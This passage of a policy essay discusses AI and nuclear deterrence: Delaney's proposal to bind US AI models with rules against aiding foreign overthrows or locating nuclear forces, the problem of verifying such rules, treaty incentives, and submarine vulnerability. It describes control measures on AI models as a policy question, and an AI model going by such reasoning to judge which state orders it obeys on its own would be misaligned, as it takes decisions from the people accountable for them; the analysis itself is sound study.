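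Delaney considers binding the AI itself. The United States could write rules for its models that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without that safeguard. A similar rule could forbid them to help locate another country's nuclear forces. In principle this would address the commitment problem, because a later president would inherit AI that refused such orders. But publishing the rule would only be another assurance, because China would still need to know that the rule worked and that no other model existed without it. Delaney also doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much, and he recommends research on verification so that governments have the option later.

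A treaty would benefit the leader if it averted sabotage, a larger Chinese arsenal or missiles set to launch within minutes. McNamara used the same reasoning about Soviet missiles in the 1960s. Pimpale therefore goes too far in arguing that the main obstacle is the leader's lack of any incentive to sign, because only its rivals would gain. Still, since 2002 the United States has refused every limit on the number of its interceptors, even when it had too few to matter to Russia, and the Shenzhen declaration promised only a dialogue.

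A government unsure of staying ahead would have a better reason to accept limits. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, while a missile submarine takes years to build and stays in service for decades. If China caught up and learned to find submarines, the United States could not replace its submarines in time. Limits on satellites and undersea sensors would then protect American submarines as well.
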